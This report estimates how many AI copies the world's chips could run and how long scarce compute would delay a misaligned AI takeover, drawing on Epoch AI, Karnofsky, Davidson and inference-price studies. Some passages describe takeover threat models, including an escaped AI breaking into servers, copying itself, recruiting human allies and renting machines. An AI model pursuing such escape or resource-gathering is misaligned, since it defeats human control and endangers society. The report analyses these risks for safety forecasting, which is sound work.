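# How long scarce computing power could limit the number of AI copies

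## The argument that scarce compute protects us, and how to test it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human society and people cannot win it back. These systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. People have long disputed how likely such goals are. Some people think that even a capable system with such goals could not, at least for now, find enough computing power (compute) to act on them, and conclude that a takeover is unlikely soon.

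The argument depends on how AI models run. Developers first train a model, adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights until the model does its tasks well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A language model writes in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long, and for every token a chip has to do arithmetic on the weights. The chip must hold the weights in memory as it works, and each separate task needs additional memory for the text read and written so far. Copying the file of weights takes very few resources, but a running copy occupies chips for as long as it works.

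The Nvidia H100 is a data-centre chip that has become the usual unit for counting AI compute, with other chips counted in "H100-equivalents". One H100 can produce something like 2,000 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights. If an agent, a single running instance of the model, needs 40 tokens a second to work at a useful speed, the chip can run 50 agents. But what matters for a takeover is the number of copies, where a copy is enough running AI to do the work of one person. One copy may take several agents or only a fraction of one, so 50 agents may do more or less work than 50 people.

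Chips are scarce now even for paying customers. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes in late March 2026, and Anthropic told subscribers they would reach the limits faster at peak hours.

### The premises

The scarcity argument has three premises:

1. A takeover needs at least a certain number of copies, the threat threshold, written N*.
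2. A hostile system can now run far fewer copies than that.
3. This will stay true for long enough to matter.

People make the argument more often in online debate than in research papers. In the usual version, an escaped system could steal neither enough hardware to keep itself running nor enough money to rent it. Home computers would help it little. The most capable models do not fit on one, and a model split across many machines has to pass large volumes of data between them for every token, which home internet connections cannot carry at a useful speed. Another version starts from an estimate by the programmer George Hotz that brains were about a thousand times more energy-efficient than the chips of the time. If chips alone close that gap, and their efficiency doubles every two years as in Moore's law, closing it takes ten doublings, or twenty years.

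### What training leaves behind

The standard reply is that a developer could run a great many copies of a model at once after training it. Training a frontier model takes vastly more chips than running one instance of it, and the developer can then use the same chips for inference, as Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord cites an estimate of "millions" of copies by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But he and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* both note that a developer can run fewer copies if the model needs a lot of inference for each task.

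AI researchers call this stock of ready hardware a compute overhang. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. At 50 agents a chip, that cluster could have run 1.2 million agents on the day training finished. Any large training run has a similar result, because during training the cluster works through trillions of tokens in a few months, doing more arithmetic on each than inference requires. Afterwards it has the raw capacity to produce tokens at a comparable rate. (In practice it falls somewhat short, since memory often limits inference before arithmetic does.)

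The overhang also grows with the size of the training run. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, a forum post by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why. Developers have usually scaled up by enlarging the model and its training data together. If both grow tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute but running each agent takes only ten times as much, so the training cluster can run ten times as many agents.

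The same post estimates the minimum number of agents the world could run. Its author counted about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in the world's graphics chips and Google's AI chips, and assumed that a quarter of this would go to running human-level AI if such AI existed. Even if training a model had taken that whole quarter for a year, the same computing power could then run it at 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. A smaller training run would produce a smaller model, and so allow more agents. The author thought a quarter was probably too high, because many chips lack the memory to run large models. The author also expected early automated AI research to come from large amounts of mediocre thinking, with many attempts at each problem, rather than from agents that each match a researcher.

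The largest number comes from Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Hundreds of millions of copies follow only if human-level AI takes a very large amount of compute to train and little to run. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Bio Anchors, the forecasting report he drew on, and the central estimate would cut the number of copies to 30 million. His training run is about 50,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which outside estimates put near 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A training run of GPT-4's size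 would provide enough compute for only about 6,000 copies for a year, using his figure for running each copy.

Another gap in the reply is that the chips left over from training belong to the developer, so a hostile system can use them only in some circumstances. If a single instance escapes and has to run on stolen or rented machines, the overhang is mostly out of its reach, and the scarcity argument keeps much of its force. If the developer deploys the misaligned model across its data centres and the copies cooperate, they start out with the developer's whole inference fleet. Karnofsky mainly had the cooperative case in mind. Much of the disagreement about whether scarcity protects anyone is about which of these two situations to expect.

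Developers never free all their chips because they keep training new models, but this has a small effect by comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that a developer does best to spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. The developer can then run about half as many copies as it could if it used all its compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes an effect in the other direction. A developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles as long as prices hold steady.

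Some critics question the threshold instead. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that they would be of much use outside certain sectors. It still considers an AI takeover plausible, because it argues that a takeover does not depend on such numbers. If that is right, N* is low and scarcity protects us less than the argument's defenders suppose, even if their copy count is right.

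### Why the shortage may not last

Even if a hostile system holds only a small share of the world's chips, the scarcity argument also depends on the shortage lasting. The compute needed for a given task keeps falling as developers find better models and software that do the same work with fewer operations (algorithmic efficiency). Hardware that can run a thousand copies of the system this year may therefore run ten thousand later, even if each copy is no more capable. Chips are also improving, and companies are buying more of them.

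A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon questioned its estimate of the chips and energy that a world with human-level AI would need. If inference costs kept falling tenfold a year, the reader asked, wouldn't the estimate be off by four or five orders of magnitude by 2030? The author replied that he had to start from some assumptions. That is fair for an estimate of one point in time, but it can't support the scarcity argument, which is about how long compute will stay scarce. To test that argument, we need to measure whether costs are falling tenfold a year and how long they can keep doing so.

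### The estimate in two formulas

The number of copies a hostile system can run is

N = s × C / c

C is the compute of the fleet, meaning all the chips available to run AI models, either worldwide or at one company. Each copy needs compute c, measured in the same units. The compute share s is the fraction of the fleet that one AI system, or a group of cooperating copies, controls. An escaped instance has a tiny s, while a misaligned model deployed throughout a large company might control several per cent of the world's fleet.

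Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the fleet is 10 million H100-equivalents, each copy needs two of them, and the hostile system controls a thousandth of the fleet. The system then has 10,000 H100-equivalents and can run 5,000 copies. If a credible takeover attempt needs 500,000 copies, the system needs 100 times the compute it has.

The second formula says how long the shortfall lasts. Let N₀ be the number of copies the hostile system can run at the start, when a dangerous capability first appears, and let g be the growth factor, the number by which the possible copies of that capability multiply in a year. After t years the system can run N₀ × gᵗ copies. Setting this equal to N* and solving for t gives the years of protection:

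T = ln(N*/N₀) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer. In the invented case, N*/N₀ is 100, so the gap closes in 2 years if the copies multiply tenfold each year and in 4.2 years if they multiply threefold.

Because T depends on the logarithm of the gap, large errors in the gap change T only modestly. Raising the threshold from 500,000 copies to 5 million adds one year of protection at g = 10 and about two years at g = 3. An error in g is more serious because it scales the whole period, and as g approaches 1 the protection becomes permanent. People who point to the overhang believe that N₀ already exceeds N*, in which case there was never any protection.

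The twenty-year estimate counts only better chips. It assumes a thousandfold gap and chip improvements that double the available compute every two years, which is a g of about 1.4 in the formula. If software efficiency also doubles every 18 months, g rises to about 2.2 and the wait drops to eight and a half years. At g = 10, the wait would be three years.

The value of g depends on changes in the compute per copy (c), the size of the fleet (C) and the hostile system's share of it (s). If c falls to a quarter of its value in a year while C grows two and a half times and s stays the same, g is 10. Keeping s fixed is a simplification, since the share could shrink if new chips go to paying customers, or grow. Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes how a lone AI could increase its share by breaking into servers, making a few copies of itself, recruiting human allies and earning money to rent more machines.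 He thought this a danger even in a world that deliberately ran few AIs, because the idle chips, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, would be there for such an AI to use.

### Preventing, delaying, and limiting the newest models

People who appeal to scarce compute may mean quite different things. One is that scarcity prevents takeover, which would require growth in copies to stop for good before the hostile system reached N*, perhaps because efficiency gains ran out and the fleet stopped growing. A shortage today is no evidence that this will happen.

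A weaker claim is that scarcity delays takeover, which requires only that T be greater than zero. The delay would matter little if nobody used it, but two years could be valuable if that were enough time to secure data centres and test models properly.

The claim that scarcity limits only the newest models is easy to confuse with both. The best model may need so much compute that few copies of it can run, while last year's best now needs far less. Suppose in the invented case that each new frontier model starts at 5,000 copies and that g is 10. Someone who tracks only the newest model will see 5,000 copies every year and may conclude that the protection is holding, but the model from two years ago has reached 500,000. If that older model was already dangerous, the protection against it has run out, unless defenders have used their own newer models to raise the number of copies an attacker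 would need. T always refers to one fixed capability and is counted from the start again for each new one.

### The order of the estimate

Putting numbers into the formulas takes nine steps:

1. Count the copies that today's chips could run, from the size of the fleet and the compute per copy.
2. Measure how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to run.
3. Turn that fall in price into a growth factor for copies, and judge how many years the growth can continue.
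4. Choose the date at which the clock starts, since a capability tends to cost most when it is new.
5. Allow for rising demand from other users, who compete for the same chips.
6. Set the threat threshold N*.
7. Compare what defenders gain from cheaper copies with what a rogue AI gains.
8. Work out T for a range of inputs.
9. Check the result against published forecasts.

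## Counting the AI copies that today's hardware could run

The number of AI copies that the world's chips could run is C / c, where C is the chips' total computing power and c is the computing power each copy needs. Outsiders can estimate C fairly well from chip sales and the power capacity of data centres. The value of c is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much AI counts as equal to one worker. Depending on that choice, estimates for a single company's chips range from a few hundred thousand copies to several hundred million.

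### What to count as one copy

Running agents are the easiest thing to count, but a number of agents gives no idea of how much work they do.

One alternative is to compare the model's output with the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so a model that writes 8 tokens a second counts as one person thinking. Using reading speed (about 240 words a minute) or typing speed (about 50) instead gives more copies from the same chips. All three estimates rest on the assumption that a token from the model is worth the same as a token from a person.

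Counting by finished work avoids that assumption. This method counts the tokens a model writes before it succeeds at a job that takes a skilled person an hour, then multiplies by eight for a working day. The result applies only to jobs the model can already do.

Another method ignores tokens and compares chips with the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Dividing a fleet's operations per second by 10¹⁵ estimates how many brains it could match with such software, which may not exist yet.

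### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It started with the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, could generate in a day.

OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the time and used about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that chips doing inference reach only 5 to 30 per cent of peak speed, which leaves around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

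Usage statistics give a similar number. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens a message is 16 trillion tokens. Programmers' direct use of the models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It also noted that Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day, but this is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) judges that a later Google total very likely includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write.

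At 380 words a minute, a person processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The other conversion uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that times people on tasks and tests whether AI systems can do them. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day. On that basis, the same 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

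Epoch AI combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It kept the thinking-speed conversion because the METR tasks are not typical of all work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

A "worker" here does eight hours of work a day, while chips run around the clock, so 7 million workers do as much work as 2.3 million copies running nonstop at human pace. Other estimates often count workers running at the same moment and must be multiplied by three to be comparable with Epoch AI's.

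The brain comparison gives a much lower figure. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, a fleet that does 10²⁵ operations a day matches only about 100,000 brains, or 350,000 people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70, or about 20 when both counts use eight-hour days. The estimates differ because 10¹⁵ operations per second would let GPT-5 write between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, far more than it needs to keep up with a person on the tasks it can do.

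Applied to the same fleet, the units compare as follows:

| What one worker counts as | Tokens a second while working | Eight-hour workers on OpenAI's inference chips |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing | 1.2 | 570 million |
| A person reading | 5.3 | 125 million |
| A person thinking | 8.4 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 finishing METR's software tasks | 28 to 280 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1,700 to 10,000 | about 350,000 |

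Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough to run 5.5 million agents at 40 tokens a second each. An agent running all day at that speed writes about 3.5 million tokens. Such an agent equals 14 workers if we convert tokens to labor at human thinking speed, but between 0.4 and 4 workers if we base the conversion on METR's tasks.

### Earlier counts

Three well-known estimates predate this one. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the chips that had trained it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹² operations per token, they could generate 3 million tokens a second. He allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, which he thought generous for everything a person writes, says and thinks, giving 300,000 copies. He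 expected about 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, assuming each new model would have ten times the weights and ten times the training data.

At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per copy, Epoch AI's figure of 220 million tokens a second for GPT-5 equals 22 million copies, about seven times what he forecast. Part of the difference is that Davidson counted a training cluster and Epoch AI counted an inference fleet. But he also expected GPT-5 to need much more computing power to run than it does. He had put GPT-4 at about 500 billion weights, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses at most 300 billion for each token.

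Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in a 2024 essay that the cost of a token from the best model would stay roughly flat because efficiency gains would offset growth in model size. His evidence was that GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He also used a low threshold for a human equivalent, an inner monologue of 100 tokens a minute, and concluded that there might be 100 million human equivalents once AI reached human level.

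Ord cites Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies, which comes from an October 2024 essay. Amodei expected the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is equivalent to at least tens or hundreds of millions of workers at human speed, so his estimate is closer to Aschenbrenner's than it looks from the number of copies alone.

### Counting copies of a model nobody has built

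For a future model, the forecaster also has to guess how the cost of running it will relate to the cost of training it. Take a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, about the largest that the power supply might allow in 2030 according to projections from 2024. Spread over 100 days, it needs hardware that does 2.2 × 10²² operations per second. If each copy writes ten words a second, the number of copies depends on the assumption about running costs:

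- *Running costs rise in step with training costs.* The size of the training run then cancels out, and the count is the same for every model. If GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion weights, as outsiders believe, it took about 6 trillion times as many operations to train as it takes to write one token. That ratio gives 52,000 copies, or 520,000 if GPT-4 uses only a tenth of its weights for each token.
- *Running costs stay flat.* In 2024 ChatGPT had perhaps 26 million daily users, each receiving 15 answers of 2,000 tokens. This comes to 9 million tokens a second, or 675,000 copies. A training run 9,000 times the size of GPT-4's then brings 6 billion copies.
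- *A copy costs as much as a brain.* The hardware runs 22 million copies.
- *A developer owns 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and its model has 100 times GPT-4's weights.* One H100 can write about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, and so about 2.6 with the larger model. The developer can run 20 million copies.

The estimates span five orders of magnitude. The hardest assumption to defend is that the compute needed to run a model rises in step with its training compute, since developers have usually enlarged the training data along with the model. Constant compute per token fits GPT-5 better, but GPT-5 writes many tokens while it reasons, so its compute per job may not be constant.

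A multiplier called capabilities per token adjusts for this problem. It is the number of tokens a person would need for a piece of work divided by the number the model needs. A value of 1 leaves the estimates unchanged. At 0.001, the model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person, which would reduce the 6 billion copies to 6 million and the 20 million to 20,000. Forecasters had to guess the value in 2024, but Epoch AI's figures now imply a value of 0.03 to 0.3 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, based on 240,000 tokens a day for a person and 0.8 to 8 million for the model. The multiplier would be above 1 for translation and could be far lower for work at the edge of what the model can do.

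### Counts for the whole world

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if chips take three months to install after sale, or 12 million if they take six. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 per cent of the operating fleet. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the fleet in total. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media.

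Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI could run 7 million AI workers on the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, or about 15 per H100. At that rate, all the AI chips now operating in the world could run 230 million workers, if the models needed as much computing power as GPT-5.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger Milkweed, makes a worldwide count from prices. In METR's tests, $80 spent on a model bought work that took people about 13 hours, or roughly $6 for each hour of human labour. Milkweed estimated that an hour of human labour takes about half an hour on an H100. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment, which is under 1 per cent of the world's knowledge workers. The method is crude because the $6 includes the AI company's profit margin and the price of an hour on an H100 includes the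 cloud company's. It also depends on the same METR research as Epoch AI's task-based conversion, so the two are not independent.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates that early-2026 servers could run 6.8 million AI workers at once. It assumes that 3.6 million chips do inference, that an eight-chip server generates 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that in normal service, and that each worker needs 100 tokens a second. The post also divides the power available for inference by the power each worker uses, which gives 15.4 million. Dividing AI companies' revenue by the monthly cost of a worker gives 5 to 9 million, but that measures what customers were buying, and the hardware could run more if they wanted it. The chip count also looks low. The post puts the worldwide stock at 6 million chips, well under half of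 Epoch AI's 16 million, although the post counts in H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate of how fast chips can generate text, for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100. The world had about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of all AI compute. Epoch AI modelled all of them running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model that scores about as well as GPT-5 on its capabilities index, and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. Together the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens, and only 500 million with 128,000. Output falls so steeply because each chip stores data on everything the model has read and has to fetch it from memory again for each new token.

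Agents tend to have long contexts. Milkweed cites a METR test in which agents read 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 over eight hours, a ratio of 58 to 1, which falls between the two longer settings. Using GPT-5's token needs on METR's tasks, 6 billion tokens a second is enough for 65 to 650 million eight-hour workers, and 500 million tokens a second is enough for 5 to 54 million. Context length therefore matters about as much as the number of tokens a job takes, but most counts leave it out.

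### The agents Anthropic runs

These are all estimates of what hardware could do, but Anthropic has published a figure for agents it actually runs, in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If those agents made all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

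Anthropic could run at least 30,000 agents. At 40 tokens a second each, they would produce 1.2 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips produced about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the agents would need around 2,600 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. Even if its models needed ten times as much computing power per token as GPT-5, the agents would use less than 3 per cent of that fleet.

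The estimate also counts agents rather than the people whose work they could do. If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5, 30,000 agents would do the work of between 13,000 and 130,000 people on tasks the agents can do. Epoch AI estimated the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000.

### Tasks, speed and idle chips

These numbers should not be read as numbers of employees, because the token counts come from jobs that models finish. On a job a model can't do, more tokens may not help. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the work of 7 million human employees. Failed attempts also use tokens, so a model that succeeds only half the time uses at least twice as many tokens per finished job.

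The number of people an agent is equivalent to can also vary widely by task. 01.me claims, with little evidence, that agents write code and documents at 10 to 100 times the rate of a person. It has better evidence on operating ordinary desktop software, where the best agent it cites succeeds about as often as people do but needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its count of digital workers glosses over how fast each one works. An agent writing 40 tokens a second takes between 42 minutes and 7 hours to finish a METR task that takes a person one hour, so it may be faster than a person or several times slower. A thousand slow agents can't replace a fast one when each step of the work depends on the last. Faster agents also need more computing power for the same work. A server can load the model's weights once for many users, but the more users it serves together, the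 slower it writes for each of them. If copies ran at the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, the same chips would probably do less work in total.

Estimates of the number of copies can be too high or too low, depending on how unused capacity is counted. Inference reaches only 5 to 30 per cent of a chip's advertised speed, so a count based on the advertised speed is 3 to 20 times too high. But part of that shortfall is capacity that companies keep spare for busy hours. 01.me halves its count to allow for this, which makes sense for a business with customers to serve, but a hostile system could use the spare chips whenever customers aren't using them.

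### A range for N₀

The estimates are easiest to compare as eight-hour workers per H100-equivalent, applied to the 16 million operating at the end of 2025:

| Basis of the count | Workers per H100-equivalent | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Operations matched to the brain | 0.7 | 12 million |
| Server speeds, at 100 tokens a second per worker | 6 | 90 million |
| Prices paid for work of known length | 6 | 100 million |
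| Epoch AI's median for OpenAI | 15 | 230 million |
| Tokens matched to human thinking speed | 170 | 2.7 billion |

The thinking-speed figure is too high for most purposes, because GPT-5 used 3 to 30 times as many tokens as a person on the tasks METR measured. The brain figure looks too low for work that models can already do. GPT-5 needs between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations to do an hour of software work, while a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would use 3.6 × 10¹⁸. The brain figure may still be a fair guide to harder work that takes many more tokens.

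A central estimate for C / c is 100 million copies worldwide, or about 6 per H100-equivalent, with a range from 10 million to 1 billion. N₀ is this number multiplied by s, the hostile system's share of compute. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could run about 10 million copies if it were used only to run models, with a range from 1 million to 100 million. These figures are for models at about GPT-5's level. The same hardware could run a tenth as many copies of a more capable model that needs ten times as much computing power for the same work.

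## Measuring how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

How fast the central count of 100 million copies grows depends largely on how fast GPT-5's level of ability gets cheaper to run. People usually quote a rate of tenfold a year. That figure goes back at least to a 2024 post, *Welcome to LLMflation*, in which Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that the cost of equivalent performance was falling about that fast. Researchers have since collected much more data, and their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because they priced different things.

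### Finding the cheapest model at a fixed score

The usual method starts with a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and a score on it. For each date since a model first reached that score, the researcher finds the cheapest model on sale that could match it. These prices step down each time a cheaper model reaches the score. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the prices:

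ln p = a − b × t

Here p is the price, t is the time in years, and a and b are the best-fit constants. The price falls by a factor of e^b each year, so b = 2.3 means a tenfold fall.

In March 2025 Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using the price of a million tokens. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on it in 2023, where guessing would score 25. The cheapest models to reach 33 per cent were:

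| Date | Cheapest model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line drops from $53 to 8 cents over these 21 months, which gives the 40-fold annual fall that Epoch AI reported for this score. Comparing the first and last prices gives a 26-fold annual fall. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months, and the price hardly moved between May and December 2024.

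Epoch AI's rates for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The slow end includes scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached in 2023 on tests of general knowledge and programming. The 900-fold rate matches the record for GPT-4o's score of 53 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where the lowest price fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents that December. A line fitted to only four models gives a fall of roughly 900-fold when extended to a full year, but nobody observed a fall that large. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops had all come in the most recent year of its data and might not persist.

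Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, sets the final price for nine of the 21 scores that Epoch AI tracked. If Phi 4 was better at the tests than at ordinary work, all nine rates of price decline are too high.

The longest record in the data supports Appenzeller's rule. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and by October 2024 a model that scored higher on general knowledge cost 7 cents. The price fell about tenfold a year on average over almost three years.

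When the record is short, the estimated rate can depend heavily on the fitting method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a LessWrong post, fits the falling costs of the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways. Ordinary regression, which treats the scatter as error in the costs, gives a halving every 2.43 months, or a 31-fold fall per year. Treating the scatter as error in the dates gives a halving every 1.03 months, or a fall of more than 3,000-fold per year. A compromise between the two gives 1.41 months, or about 365-fold per year. The post acknowledges that its record for this benchmark is short and leaves out many small, cheap models.

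### Counting tokens as well as their price

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, can use far more tokens than earlier models did. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens and writes 20,000 tokens per question, while another charges $10 per million and writes 500. The first is ten times cheaper per token, but its answers cost 2 cents each and the second model's cost half a cent. To count copies, we need the cost of a finished answer, because we define a copy by the amount of work it does.

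Price per token can also understate how fast a capability gets cheaper, because it misses savings from using fewer tokens. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, developers can train models to reason more concisely, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs. These researchers at MIT took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider was charging, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They covered GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME), and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. For each benchmark they fitted

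ln(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

so that β₂ measures how cost changes over time among models with the same score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year. When they included every model, the annual factors were smaller by almost half. Their explanation is that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed or skills outside the benchmarks.

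The software estimate is similar to the others but very uncertain, because SWE-bench Verified had 21 price points from 19 models, while GPQA Diamond had 138 from 93. This uncertainty matters for estimating the number of AI copies, since the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are the closest of the three benchmarks to a day's work.

Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons why their rates were lower than Epoch AI's 2025 rates. They counted the extra tokens that newer models write, left out the early years of the market, and had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. They also cited a 2025 study by Erol and colleagues, which found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 a year on another.

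Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into score bands and found that the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI had also found that higher scores tended to get cheaper faster. So one rate cannot describe all capabilities, and for the threat threshold we care about the demanding ones.

The most recent estimate comes from Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). They used five benchmarks with data from 2023 on: GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics, FrontierMath's research-level mathematics, chess puzzles and game puzzles. For each score, they found the lowest cost of reaching it at each date, taking into account how many tokens the model used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which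 compounds to the 13-fold annual fall in Epoch AI's headline.

The cost of a given score fell 39 to 43 per cent a quarter for the games and 50 to 52 per cent for mathematics, or 7- to 9-fold and 16- to 19-fold a year. The time since a model first reached the score made a bigger difference. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost fell 66 per cent a quarter just after a model reached the score and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Those rates would cut the cost 75-fold and 4.7-fold if they lasted a year. Pplware reports that three of the five benchmarks show this slowdown.

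In the report's best-known example, OpenAI's o3 could answer GPQA Diamond questions with 81 per cent accuracy for about 30 cents each in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, matched that accuracy for 0.04 cents each, a 725-fold fall. The price fell at least 80-fold a year, six times the average rate in the same report, so the example is a poor guide to the typical case.

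### Pricing the whole market

Economists usually measure prices with an index that covers everything on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one for AI models sold to programmers, using 21,024 list prices from 86 providers. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That makes tokens about 1.7 times cheaper each year, far short of a tenfold fall.

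To hold capability constant, Zhu first combined the scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number, θ, for each model. The index then comes from a regression over all the models on sale:

ln(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ

The term β × θ accounts for better models costing more, so δₜ is the price level in month t at any given capability. The index is the monthly change in δₜ. Zhu re-estimated the equation over a moving 13-month window because the extra price buyers paid for capability shrank over the period.

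Zhu also calculated the kind of index that many statistical agencies use, which follows the price of each existing model from month to month, and it fell only 7 per cent a year. Developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and most of the improvement comes when they release a better model at a similar price. New models therefore account for all of the 40 per cent fall. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when the smaller versions of GPT-5 did. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

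An index moves more slowly than the cheapest price because it averages over every model on sale. If nine equally capable models cost $5 and a tenth arrives at 50 cents, the cheapest price falls tenfold, but an index that takes the geometric mean of all ten prices falls 21 per cent. The nine old models stay in the index for as long as they are on sale, even if everyone has stopped using them.

Zhu's index doesn't weight models by how much people use them, which probably matters a good deal. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a similar index fell 7-fold over the year without weights and 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by tokens bought. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but the weighted result is much closer to those of the other studies.

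The averaging explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI had done. The lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year at the level of the median model in January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year at the cutoff for the top quarter of models. Both declines are far slower than those found by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues.

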